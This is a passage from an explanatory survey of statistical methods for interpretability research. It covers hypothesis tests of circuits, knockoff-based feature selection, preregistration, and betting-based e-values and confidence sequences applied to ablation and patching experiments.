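The most thorough use of ordinary hypothesis tests on circuits is by Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They treat a circuit as a set of connections between components and ask whether it behaves as an ideal circuit would. Each of their three main tests has its own null hypothesis:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the chance that the circuit scores higher than the full model is within 0.1 of one half.
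- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the score of what remains of the model is statistically independent of the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing a given connection from the circuit changes the score more than removing a useless connection does, more than 90% of the time. To get useless connections for comparison, they add random paths to the circuit and assume that these do nothing. They test every connection and apply the Bonferroni correction.

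They tried the tests on six circuits. Tracr, a program that turns code into network weights, built two of them into tiny networks, so the correct circuits were known. Two more, from small models, are the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, and the docstring circuit, which predicts variable names in Python documentation. The last two, from GPT-2 small, are the IOI circuit and a "greater-than" circuit, which completes phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

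| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | disputed |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The main results list the docstring circuit as passing the minimality test, but an appendix to the same paper lists it as failing, with fewer than half of its connections standing out from random ones. The IOI circuit failed the equivalence test by a wide margin, outscoring the full model on only 24% of prompts. The other three circuits found in trained models did so on 3% to 10%. Shi and colleagues could also remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on how well either circuit matched the model.

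In all three tests, the null hypothesis is what the circuit's discoverer hopes is true, so the circuit passes if the test fails to reject. This reverses the usual incentive, because someone who wants their circuit to pass benefits from using very little data and stopping early, before the test can detect a flaw. The induction dataset has only 40 sequences, which may partly explain the p-value of 0.67 for independence. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the ideal. With enough data, though, almost any circuit found in a trained model would fail the independence test, since even a small leftover dependence would lead to rejection.

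They also devised two more forgiving tests in which rejecting the null counts in the circuit's favor. The first checks whether the circuit matches the model better than at least 90% of random circuits do. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections. The second checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one of equal size. All four circuits found in trained models passed when the random circuits were drawn from the rest of the model, and all but docstring passed when they were drawn from the whole model. These circuits are far from random, although they fall short of the ideal. For a researcher who wants to know whether a finding could be a fluke, comparing the circuit with random ones is more useful than testing it against the ideal.

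### Knockoffs: a fake twin for every feature

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled the FDR in a different way. The question was which features in Pythia-70M, a small language model, carry information about whether a film review is positive or negative. The method, called Model-X knockoffs, comes from Emmanuel Candès and colleagues (2018) and works as follows:

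1. Run 4,096 sentences from reviews through the model and record the SAE features at one layer. Of the 32,768 features, keep the 512 with the highest average activation.
2. Give each feature a knockoff, a column of artificial values that has the same pattern of correlations with the other features. The computer generates it without using the sentiment labels, so it can contain no extra information about them.
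3. Fit one regression that predicts sentiment from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes useless coefficients toward zero.
4. For each feature, compute W, the size of its own coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient.
5. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) is at most 0.10, and select the features with W ≥ t.

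If a feature is uninformative, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be −0.2 as +0.2. The number of large negative values therefore estimates the number of uninformative features among the large positive ones. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed it. For the ratio to be at most 0.10, no more than 11 features can have had a W of −0.158 or lower.

Enkhbayar suggests reporting that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. That is slightly too strong, because the FDR is an average over repetitions of the experiment, and the share of false discoveries in any one list can be higher than 10%.

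Concluding that the other 75% of the features are noise is a more serious mistake, because the method limits false findings among the features it selects, not the number of real features it misses. In the example of 1,000 features, Benjamini–Hochberg missed 30 of the 50 that mattered. Enkhbayar's selection may also have missed features that matter. Of the 383 features that were not selected, 203 had a positive W, and the average W was slightly above zero. If all 383 were useless, the average should have been zero or below, since the selection had already removed the large positive values.

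A feature that is truly null in this method may still carry information about sentiment. The null hypothesis is that the feature adds no such information once we know all the other features. For example, if two features both respond to the word "terrible", either one may be redundant given the other.

The 10% guarantee is also in doubt. As *SelectPFN* (2026) notes, Model-X knockoffs require knowing how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar approximated that distribution with a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. But SAE features are never negative and are usually zero, and one of the ten highest-ranked features was active on only 5% of inputs. A Gaussian knockoff of that feature takes negative values and is almost never exactly zero, so the two are not interchangeable. A useless feature might then beat its knockoff more than half the time. Statisticians have developed knockoffs for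 non-Gaussian data and ways to average over many random sets of knockoffs. Enkhbayar used a single random seed, so we do not know how much the list of 129 would change with another.

Enkhbayar recognizes that a feature's association with sentiment does not show that the model uses the feature. Guo and colleagues give an example of a strongly associated feature with little effect on the output, though they chose it after seeing the results. When Gemma-2-9B had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the feature that their activation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.35 to 0.40. Correcting for multiple tests makes the answer more reliable only for the question tested, which in Enkhbayar's case is whether features are associated with sentiment.

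### Pass marks set in advance

A plan can also fix what counts as success. Before the analysis in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical pass marks for a complete description of a small network that tracks nested brackets. McCann then checked the description against that network and four others trained from different starting points, after lining up their internal parts as well as possible.

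| What McCann compared | Pass mark | Same network | Other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities (divergence) | below 0.0001 | 0.00017 | 0.00002 to 0.00019 |
| Weights (largest mean squared error) | below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Predicted and measured patching effects (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Predicted and measured ablation effects (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

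McCann argues that a claim that misses such a pass mark has failed in a specific way, and its author cannot quietly replace it with a weaker one. The 0.00017 in the top row looks tiny and would have been easy to present as a success without a pass mark, but McCann reports it as a near miss. McCann credits the pass marks with three of the project's most useful results. One of these, that separately trained networks have much the same features in rotated directions, came from trying to explain why the description failed on the other networks.

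The project also shows why a plan has to fix the measurement as well as the pass mark. McCann originally planned to predict patching effects with a fast approximation, but replaced it after its correlation with the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 across five networks. The new method's predictions equal the measured effects by a mathematical identity, apart from rounding, so the description automatically passes the two correlation marks on the original network. It also passes the mark for weights, because McCann built it from that network's own weights. McCann discloses all this, as well as cutting one test from 100 million samples to 10 million to save time. Of the four marks, only the one for output probabilities was a real test on the original network, and the description missed it.

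### Preregistration in practice

Preregistration means putting a dated plan on record before collecting the data, usually on a public website. Clinical trials have long required it, and psychologists took it up after many of their best-known results failed to replicate. Several interpretability projects adopted it in 2026. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) studies the geometry around SAE features in a Gemma model. Its plan ruled out peeking at the results and stopping or extending the study because of them, and the outcome was the opposite of what the study set out to show. For *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which runs thousands of variants of one circuit analysis, the researchers drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible result.

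A failed prediction can lead to a better measure. In *HiPACE* (2026), the preregistered measure of a common SAE fault gave a correlation of +0.41, the opposite sign to the one predicted, and the researchers traced this to a flaw in the measure. They developed a new measure on part of the data, froze it, and tested it on groups of features they had not yet scored. Readers can see which measure came first and why the researchers replaced it.

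*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels every analysis as preregistered, post hoc, exploratory or pilot. One preregistered test found a gain of 6.4 percentage points on a set of math problems. The plan required 8.25, so the paper lists the result as unclear.

Plans can also prevent researchers from overcounting their data. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) describes a repeat of an IOI patching analysis on 24 new prompts written from eight templates. The researchers froze the plan, the prompts and the code before running anything. Although they made 576 sets of measurements, they treated the eight templates as the units of evidence and did not report p-values for a wider population.

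### Exploration and private trial runs

One objection, in the spirit of Olah and Jermyn, is that nobody can plan a discovery. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, replies, much as Nanda does, that exploration is fine as long as researchers label it as exploration. A surprising result that later survives a preregistered test is more convincing than one that researchers seem to have expected all along. Vaccaro also allows staged plans, with rules such as switching to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. But most interpretability work is still exploratory, and preregistration has little to offer it.

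Another objection is that preregistration is pointless when experiments are almost free. The economist John Horton and colleagues wrote of a $1, 30-second experiment that "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." Vaccaro thinks the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because researchers can try many versions of an experiment and leave no trace. To show how much the choice of version matters, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment testing whether an irrelevant number sways language models, as it often does people. The results ranged from a strong effect in the expected direction to a strong effect in the opposite direction.

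But quick experiments also make preregistration easy to fake. When doctors register a trial, the data do not exist yet, whereas GPT-2 small has been available to anyone for years. A researcher can run the whole experiment privately, keep the version that works, write a plan for it and then "run" it officially. With the same prompts and software, the official run may reproduce the private one exactly. Freezing the files proves that nobody has changed the plan since a certain date, but not that nobody ran the experiment before. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers disclose their pilot runs and declare that data collection has not begun. This helps honest researchers keep track of what they did and makes lying riskier, but it still relies on their word.

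### Waiting for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to rule out private runs. The researcher finalizes the experiment on current models, then registers the plan and a rule for which future models are eligible. The researcher runs the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterward. Nobody outside the company that makes that model can have tried the experiment on it in advance.

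They tested the idea on studies that use language models to label text. In one task, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the true share was presumably zero. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the later day had fewer about half the time. They tried 11 setups on 20 models and counted a setup as a "hack" if it produced a false effect of at least three percentage points. The hack failed on the next model released in 17 of 23 cases on the reviews and 32 of 44 on the diaries. They also preregistered their own study, in which six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on the new one. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

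The 73% figure for the diaries is close to what chance alone would produce. Each setup labeled only 100 pairs of days, so a false effect of three points meant 53 answers out of 100 in the desired direction. If the answers were coin tosses, 31% of setups would reach that by luck, and 69% of those would fail on the next try. The protocol may therefore work here mainly as any fresh sample would, by giving lucky results a chance to disappear. That is still the protection needed against optional stopping.

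Interpretability researchers would find the protocol harder to follow. They need access to a model's activations, so they would have to wait for a model with public weights and then perhaps train an SAE on it. The claim also has to make sense for a different model. A feature in GPT-2 small has no numbered counterpart in the next release, and McCann's rotated directions suggest that even the same network, retrained from a different initialization, would not hold it in the same place. A more general claim could apply to the new model, such as Trott's finding that heads attending to the previous token appear at about the same point in training. If the claim failed there, it might still be true of the old model.

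For small models, a researcher could avoid the wait by registering the plan and then training a new copy from a different random starting point. Nobody could have run the experiment on that copy before the plan was registered, and the test would also show whether the finding depends on one particular training run.

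## The case for betting: e-values, test martingales and confidence sequences

Every plan in the previous section requires researchers to commit to a number of prompts, or at least a maximum, before they see any results. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, note that decades of disapproval from statisticians have hardly changed what researchers do. They cite an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. One psychologist, whose team had peeked after every few participants, recalled that "this did not seem like p-hacking. It seemed like saving money." Ramdas and colleagues would rather give researchers a test they can check as often as they like.

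A betting test treats an experiment as a series of bets against the null hypothesis. If the null is true, the bets are fair and no strategy makes money on average. A researcher who makes a lot of money anyway either has been very lucky or has good evidence that the null is false.

### Thirty prompts as thirty bets

Take the researcher who compared the repeated-name feature with its control and won on 14 of the first 20 prompts, then on eight of the next ten. Suppose they start with one unit of play money. Before each prompt, they bet 40% of their current wealth, at even odds, that ablating the feature will do more damage than ablating the control. A win multiplies their wealth by 1.4 and a loss multiplies it by 0.6:

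after 14 wins in 20: 1.4¹⁴ × 0.6⁶ = 5.2

after 22 wins in 30: 1.4²² × 0.6⁸ = 27.5

To keep the type I error rate at 5%, the researcher rejects the null once wealth reaches 1/0.05, or 20. A wealth of 5.2 is encouraging but too low, so they run ten more prompts. Wealth rises to 27.5, so they can reject the null and either stop there or continue testing.

The earlier correction for two looks gave p = 0.024, but it assumed that the researcher would have given up after 30 prompts. The wealth of 27.5 does not depend on what they would have done. Dividing one by the wealth gives a p-value of 0.036, which is valid for any stopping rule. This is weaker evidence than 0.024, and much weaker than the uncorrected 0.008.

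If the researcher continued and lost on the next five prompts, their wealth would fall to 2.1. They could still reject the null at the 5% level, because the guarantee covers the chance of ever reaching 20, but a reader would be right to find the result less convincing than before.

### Three definitions

An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most one if the null hypothesis is true. An e-value of one is neutral, and larger values are evidence against the null. The multiplier from a single prompt is an e-value because, under the null, it is equally likely to be 1.4 or 0.6, so its expected value is 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1. The researcher's wealth after a fixed number of prompts is also an e-value.

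A test martingale is the whole history of such a bettor's wealth. In symbols, it is a sequence M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on that starts at M₀ = 1, is never negative, and satisfies

E[Mₜ | the first t − 1 results] = Mₜ₋₁

when the null is true. Whatever has happened so far, the bettor expects to have the same amount after the next bet as before it.

The null hypothesis in the example is that ablating the feature has no more effect than ablating the control. This is slightly broader than a fair coin, because it also covers features that do less damage than their controls. If the true win rate is 45%, the average multiplier is 0.96 and the bettor tends to lose money. Statisticians call a process that stays level or shrinks on average a supermartingale, and everything below also holds for supermartingales.

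An e-process is a sequence that is an e-value at whatever stopping time the researcher chooses. Every test martingale is an e-process, but some null hypotheses are so broad that no single bet can be fair under every distribution they include and still make money. Ramdas and colleagues give the example of exchangeability, the hypothesis that the order of the data carries no information. The solution is to bet against each distribution in a separate game and report the lowest wealth across the games.

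Jean Ville introduced test martingales in 1939, and Herbert Robbins and his students used them to build tests in the 1960s. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk later made betting games a foundation for probability theory. Research on the subject grew rapidly in 2019, when several groups posted papers. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) describes the term "e-value" as about five years old.

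The multipliers 1.4 and 0.6 are 0.7/0.5 and 0.3/0.5, so the final wealth is the probability of the results if the win rate were 70%, divided by their probability if it were 50%. This is a likelihood ratio, a much older quantity. In such a simple case it is also a Bayes factor, which connects betting to the view that stopping rules do not matter.

### Why wealth rarely reaches 20

Ville proved that if the null is true, the chance that a test martingale ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 5%, the argument goes as follows:

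1. Suppose the null is true. The researcher bets until their wealth reaches 20 or they have used N prompts, whichever comes first, and then puts the money away.
2. Every bet is fair, so average wealth is the same after each prompt as before it. Money that the researcher has put away does not change. Average wealth after N prompts is therefore still one.
3. Let q be the chance that wealth reaches 20 within N prompts. In those cases the researcher ends with at least 20. In all other cases they end with at least zero, because wealth is never negative. The average is therefore at least 20 × q.
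4. Since the average is one, 20 × q is at most one, and q is at most 5%.
5. The bound is the same for a hundred prompts or a billion, so it also holds for a researcher who never has to stop.

This is Ville's inequality. The researcher in the proof stops as soon as wealth reaches 20, which is the most aggressive way to look for a rejection. Anyone who stops with wealth of 20 or more must have reached 20 at some point, so no other stopping rule can raise the error rate above 5%.

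The bound is fairly tight. If a bettor stakes 40% each time, their wealth is between 20 and 28 when it first passes the threshold. With no limit on the number of prompts, the true chance of a false rejection is therefore between 1/28 (3.6%) and 1/20 (5%).

A p-value doesn't protect against optional stopping, because its threshold grows only as fast as chance variation does. At 1,000 prompts, a one-sided test needs 527 wins to reject the null, while the bettor who stakes 40% needs 607. In simulations by Ly and colleagues, repeated p-values gave 43% false rejections and e-values gave 3.6%.

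### How much to bet

The 40% bet will probably miss a feature that truly beats its control on 55% of prompts. Such a feature would win about 550 times in 1,000, which is enough for the ordinary test but far short of the 607 wins the bet needs. The researcher's chance of ever reaching 20 with this feature is only about one in five, however many prompts they run. The size of the bet doesn't affect the guarantee against false positives, but it does affect the chance of detecting a real effect.

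If p is the true win rate and λ is the share of wealth that the researcher bets each time, the average growth in the logarithm of wealth per prompt is

G = p × ln(1 + λ) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − λ).

G is largest when λ = 2p − 1. For a win rate of 75% the best bet is half of current wealth, and for 60% it is a fifth. This is the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956. The average number of prompts needed to reach 20 is roughly ln 20, or about 3, divided by G. If G is negative, wealth tends to shrink in the long run, though it can still pass 20 by chance first.

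| Share bet each time | Wealth after 14 wins in 20 | Wealth after 22 wins in 30 | Prompts to reach 20, true win rate 75% | Prompts to reach 20, true win rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 | 3.5 | 66 | 199 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 9.3 | 37 | 149 |
| 40% | 5.2 | 27.5 | 24 | wealth shrinks |
| 50% | 4.6 | 29.2 | 23 | wealth shrinks |
| 80% | 0.2 | 1.1 | 78 | wealth shrinks |

Although wealth itself is the evidence, the bettor maximizes its logarithm because maximizing average wealth would mean betting everything every time, and the first loss would then be ruinous. With a 75% win rate, the chance of surviving 30 such bets is 0.02%. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and insist on avoiding it, because a bettor with no money cannot respond to later evidence, however strong.

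Betting too much is worse than betting too little. For a feature with a 60% win rate, half the ideal bet gives three quarters of the ideal growth, while double the ideal bet gives slightly negative growth. Investors who are unsure of their odds often bet half of what Kelly's formula recommends, and a researcher with only a rough idea of the win rate could do the same.

The table also shows that the rejection in the example depended on a good guess at the bet size. Any fixed bet between about 32% and 60% would have reached 20 by the thirtieth prompt, but a 20% bet would have reached only 9.3. The 40% bet is the one that does best on 14 wins in 20, so a skeptical reader would want to know that the researcher chose it before seeing those 20 results.

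The researcher can avoid guessing by dividing the starting money among many bettors, each with a different fixed bet, and adding up what they have at the end. This is called the method of mixtures, and it works because an average of test martingales is a test martingale. If the researcher spread the money evenly over all win rates from 50% to 100%, they would have 2.5 after 20 prompts and 11.8 after 30. The drawback of not guessing is that they would need a few more wins to reject.

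Another way is to estimate the win rate from the results so far and bet accordingly on the next prompt. Vovk and Wang (2022), in *Merging sequential e-values via martingales*, simulated several strategies on data with a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Bettors who updated their estimate eventually overtook one who always bet as if the effect were 0.1. The ideal strategy was to bet on 0.3 from the start, but that requires knowing the true effect in advance.

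Misjudging the effect size increases the required sample much more for some betting strategies than for others. Ly and colleagues studied two-group comparisons in which researchers wanted 80% power. When the true effect was 0.2 standard deviations, the fastest-growing strategy for that effect required planning for 531 participants per group. If researchers had tuned it to an effect of 0.5 instead, they would have needed 2,612. The strategy that Ly and colleagues recommend as a default spreads its bets over a range of effects, and the same mistake raises the required number only from 596 to 814.

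### Intervals from many games at once

Researchers usually want to know how large an effect is as well as whether it exists. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) turns the betting game into an interval for the average of any score that always lies between 0 and 1. The method doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

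The idea is to bet against every possible value of the average at once. For each candidate value m, the researcher starts a separate game with one unit of money. A score of x multiplies the wealth in that game by

1 + λ(x − m).

If the true average is m, then x − m is zero on average, so the bet is fair. The researcher can choose a positive λ to bet that the true average is above m or a negative λ to bet that it is below, as long as wealth cannot become negative. In the game against m = 0.3 with λ = 1, a score of 0.5 multiplies wealth by 1.2 and a score of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.8.

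After each prompt, the researcher keeps every m whose game has never reached 20 and discards the rest. By Ville's inequality, the game against the true average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the true average has at least a 95% chance of never being discarded. The values that remain after each prompt form a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that have at least a 95% chance of all containing the true average. The researcher can stop when the interval is narrow enough or when it excludes some value of interest.

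For wins and losses, there is a simple version in which the researcher spreads the money evenly over all possible win rates. After k wins in n prompts, the wealth in the game against m is

1 / [(n + 1) × the probability of exactly k wins in n if the win rate is m].

With 22 wins in 30, the win rates for which wealth is below 20 run from 46% to 92%. An ordinary 95% interval, which is valid only if the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance, runs from 56% to 86%. With 220 wins in 300, the betting interval is 64% to 81% and the ordinary one is 68% to 78%. The betting interval at 30 prompts includes 50%, although the 40% bettor had already rejected it, because this version also bets on win rates below 50% and on many others that turn out to be wrong.

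For scores that vary little, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas get much narrower intervals by betting more. One of their rules sets the bet on prompt t at

λₜ = √[2 ln(2/α) / (s² × t × ln(t + 1))],

up to a maximum such as one half, where s² is an estimate of the variance from the earlier scores. The bets also get smaller as data accumulate, which lets the interval keep narrowing toward the true average. Older methods that use only the range of the scores have to allow for the largest possible variance.

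The method is better suited to interpretability measures that are bounded. The fall in the probability of "Mary" after an ablation is always between −1 and 1, so it is easy to rescale. The logit difference and the recovery score from activation patching have no upper limit. Clipping extreme values would make the interval valid again, but only for the average of the clipped scores.

A confidence sequence doesn't remove the exaggeration that comes from stopping when the results look good. The interval is wide enough to contain the true value with the stated probability, but its center still tends to be too high after an early stop. Ly and colleagues list this bias among the method's disadvantages.

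### When to multiply and when to average

E-values make it easy to combine experiments. Suppose the researcher treats the ten extra prompts as a new experiment. Eight wins and two losses give an e-value of 1.4⁸ × 0.6² = 5.3, and multiplying this by the 5.2 from the first experiment gives 27.5, as before.

Multiplication is valid when the e-values are independent, because the expected value of their product is then the product of their expected values, which is at most one. It is also valid under a weaker condition, which Vovk and Wang call sequential, that each e-value has an expected value of at most one given the earlier results. The second team can therefore read the first team's paper, decide that the result is worth pursuing, and design a better experiment. The teams can still multiply their e-values as long as the second team uses new data to test the same null hypothesis. Grünwald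 (2025), in the lecture *Many Problems with P-values*, contrasts this with the common habit of pooling everyone's data and recalculating the p-value, which is a form of p-hacking if the first result prompted the second study.

The product of e-values computed from the same data may not be an e-value. Suppose a researcher bets everything on one prompt using one metric, so the e-value is two for a win and zero for a loss. A second metric that always agrees with the first gives the same e-value. Under the null hypothesis, the product is four or zero with equal probability, so its expected value is two, which exceeds the limit of one for an e-value.

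The average of e-values is always an e-value, however strongly they depend on each other, because each has an expected value of at most one and so does their average. If the logit difference gives an e-value of 30 and the probability of "Mary" gives 4 on the same prompts, the researcher can report 17. The weights don't have to be equal, but the researcher must choose them before seeing the data. Vovk and Wang report that when the dependence is unknown, essentially no other method that treats all the e-values alike does better than the plain average.

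Averaging weakens the combined evidence when many e-values are small. If nine of ten metrics have e-values near zero, the tenth needs an e-value of about 200 for the average to reach 20. For long lists of separate hypotheses, such as the features in a dictionary, the e-BH procedure uses e-values to control the false discovery rate.

### What the researcher must decide before each result

The guarantee depends on the researcher fixing each bet before seeing the result it is about. They can use everything that has already happened, so after a run of losses they may bet less, switch to another control, write prompts from a new template or give up. The decision to stop has to follow the same rule. *E-values as statistical evidence*, a 2026 comparison of e-values with other measures, states explicitly that whether to stop at a given point may depend only on the data up to that point.

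Quick experiments make it easy to break this rule by accident, because a researcher may run 1,000 prompts in one batch and have all the results on disk before placing any bets. The test is still valid if a script goes through the results in a fixed order with a fixed betting rule, but not if the researcher reads the results before deciding where to bet heavily. No testing method protects against selective reporting like that in Ly and colleagues' example, where someone collects 90 observations, removes 50 as "outliers" because they lowered the e-value, and reports the other 40.

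Choosing the size of the bet afterward also breaks the guarantee. The best bet in hindsight gives a wealth of roughly e^(z²/2), where z is wins minus losses, divided by √n. Wealth then reaches 20 once z reaches 2.45. This threshold is fixed, like the 1.96 in an ordinary test, so sampling to a foregone conclusion becomes possible again.

The same is true of choosing the score or the null hypothesis afterward. A researcher who calculates e-values for ten different scores and reports the largest has up to a 50% chance of passing the threshold of 20 when the null is true. Choosing among features is worse. In the earlier search through 20,000 useless features with 200 prompts each, the luckiest feature won on about 128 prompts. Betting 40% of the current total on each prompt would have turned one unit into about 540. Allowing for the size of the search raises the threshold to 20 × 20,000, or 400,000,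 far above what this feature reached. With a feature that truly wins on 75% of prompts, the same betting would typically turn one unit into tens of billions.

In his lecture, Grünwald says that "e-hacking" is "harder, but possible". It is harder mainly because the easiest trick, stopping at a lucky moment, no longer works. Adjusting the bet may also gain little on a given dataset. For 22 wins in 30, the best possible bet gives an e-value of 29.9 instead of 27.5. But the other tricks are still available, and someone who tries enough of them can get a large e-value from noise. Ly and colleagues therefore recommend preregistering the hypotheses and the betting strategy. The plan doesn't need to include a sample size, but most of the other difficulties with preregistration remain, including the possibility of a private trial run.

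Betting also doesn't solve the problem of clustered data. Suppose a researcher writes ten prompts from each template, and the wording of each template makes all ten come out the same way. If half of all templates favor the feature and half favor the control, the overall win rate is 50%. But ten wins in a row multiply wealth by 1.4¹⁰, or about 29, so the researcher has a 50% chance of rejecting the null after the first template. The bets aren't fair given the results already seen, because the first result from a template determines the other nine. Betting once per template, on whether the feature did more damage on average, would fix this.

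### The price in power

The most common objection to betting is that it wastes data. If a researcher knows exactly when they will stop, an ordinary test is more likely than a betting test to detect a real effect. The comparison below gives each method at most 30 prompts and assumes the feature truly beats its control 75% of the time.

| Method | False positive rate | Power | Average number of prompts |
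|---|---|---|---|
| One test at 30 prompts | 4.9% | 89% | 30 |
| Planned looks at 20 and 30 (15 and 21 wins needed) | 3.3% | 82% | 24 |
| Betting 50%, with a look after every prompt | 3.1% | 76% | 20 |

Here betting has the lowest power but uses the fewest prompts. The bettor can continue past 30 prompts, and power reaches 83% by prompt 35. A researcher who wants 80% power needs 23 prompts for a single test, whereas a bettor has to allow for up to 35 but stops after 21 on average.

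Ly and colleagues found much the same for comparisons of two groups. To detect an effect of half a standard deviation with 80% power, the ordinary test needs 64 participants per group. Their default betting strategy requires planning for 100 but stops after an average of 59. If the true effect is 0.6, the betting strategy stops after an average of 46, whereas the ordinary test still uses all 64. They say the worst case typically takes 40% to 70% more data across many kinds of test.

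Ly and colleagues also reanalyzed two sets of psychology replications, each carried out by dozens of laboratories. The first study tested whether people hold an adult more responsible than a baby for the same harm, and it replicated well. An ordinary test with 22 participants per group would have succeeded in 48 of 61 laboratories. Betting succeeded in 51, with about 17 participants per group. Ly and colleagues report that betting needed roughly 73% fewer participants than the full original samples, but the ordinary test would have achieved most of that reduction too. Betting needed about 21% fewer participants than the ordinary test.

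The second study tested whether copying out a story about an unethical act makes people want cleaning products. The effect mostly failed to replicate, and only one of 57 laboratories reached an e-value of 20. The betting method used about 25 participants per group, compared with 16 for an ordinary test with the same target power. It takes longer when it finds no effect, because sampling continues until the planned maximum.

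This second case may be more typical in interpretability research. Most features in a dictionary have nothing to do with a given behavior, so a search that allows 35 prompts per feature will use nearly all 35 on nearly every feature. The researcher can save data by dropping any feature whose wealth has fallen very low. This doesn't affect the type I error rate, but it will sometimes discard a good feature that started badly.

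How betting tests compare with group-sequential tests depends on how often researchers look at the data. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a trial of two treatments with 20 evenly spaced looks. The group-sequential test had 86% power and the betting test had 72%, and both stopped after about 140 patients per treatment on average. Under continuous monitoring, the betting test had the advantage. Sokolova and Sokolov recommend group-sequential tests when the schedule is fixed and standard, and e-values when unplanned looks or extensions are likely. The recommendation for e-values fits a researcher who watches ablation results as they arrive.

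### How anytime validity can be free

Koning and van Meer (2025) argue in *Anytime Validity is Free* that a researcher can look at the data early without giving up power. They show how to convert any ordinary test with a fixed sample size into one that is valid at every earlier moment and gives the same result at the end.

Suppose the researcher plans a single test after 30 prompts, which rejects the null if there are at least 20 wins. After each prompt, they use the results so far to calculate the chance that the test will reject if the null is true. Before the first prompt, this chance is 4.9%, the test's type I error rate. After 14 wins in 20 prompts, it is 37.7%, the chance of at least six wins in the remaining ten. After 30 prompts, it is either 100% or zero.

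This running probability is a martingale, because today's forecast is always the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts. Dividing it by its starting value gives the wealth of a bettor who begins with one unit. The researcher with 14 wins in 20 has 37.7/4.9, or about 7.6 units, compared with 5.2 from the 40% bet. They finish with just over 20 units if they get at least 20 wins, and with nothing otherwise.

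The difference in power can be large. Koning and van Meer consider 100 measurements with a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations. The ordinary test and the version they derive from it both detect the effect 91% of the time. A standard betting test detects it 79% of the time even if the bettor knows the effect size, and 47% of the time if the bettor has to learn it from the data.

The researcher can also use the running probability to switch to a new experiment partway through. Someone who has 14 wins in 20 and decides that the control was badly chosen can design a new experiment of any size and test its data at a significance level of 37.7%, the running probability at that point. The overall type I error rate is still at most 4.9%. Statisticians who design clinical trials have used this principle since 2004. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows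 that their methods and e-values can produce the same sequential tests.

The test stays valid at earlier looks, up to a sample size fixed in advance, without losing power, but it may not reject early. In the example, the researcher can be sure of an early rejection only after winning 20 times, when the remaining prompts can no longer change the verdict. With continuous measurements, the researcher can't be sure before the end, because an extreme final measurement could always reverse the result. Other betting strategies give up some power at the end in exchange for a better chance of finishing early. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (2026) works out the best bets for yes-or-no outcomes when the number of patients is limited, either to maximize power or to minimize the average sample size.

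The other drawback appears if the researcher wants to continue past the planned end. Koning and van Meer say they do not recommend their converted tests for everyone, partly because such a test usually leaves an unsuccessful researcher with nothing. Someone who gets 19 wins in 30 misses the threshold by one, so their wealth drops to zero and no new data can raise it. With the 40% bet, the same results would leave them with a wealth of 2.2, and seven more wins in a row would take it past 20.

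## Betting methods tried on circuits and features

In the summer of 2026, two researchers tried betting methods on interpretability experiments. In July, Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* described a test for individual SAE features. In August, Asiaee, who works in biostatistics at Vanderbilt University, published a general method for circuits and simplified networks. Asiaee's circuit experiment tests whether restoring a few attention heads is enough to bring a behavior back, while Khera's test checks whether removing a feature harms the behavior. The two can give very different results for the same component.

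### Turning a score into an average

A betting interval needs scores between 0 and 1. Asiaee asks the researcher to declare three things:

- an input distribution, the rule for drawing prompts or images
- an intervention distribution, the rule for choosing what to change inside the network
- a score between 0 and 1 for each run

The estimand, the quantity the experiment is meant to measure, is the average score over all inputs and interventions that these rules can produce.

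For activation patching, the score is the recovery score, clipped to between zero and one. If the researcher always patches the same three heads, the intervention distribution contains just one intervention. For a simplified version of a network, the score is one if it and the original network give different answers after matching interventions, and zero if they agree. Fidelity is one minus the average score.

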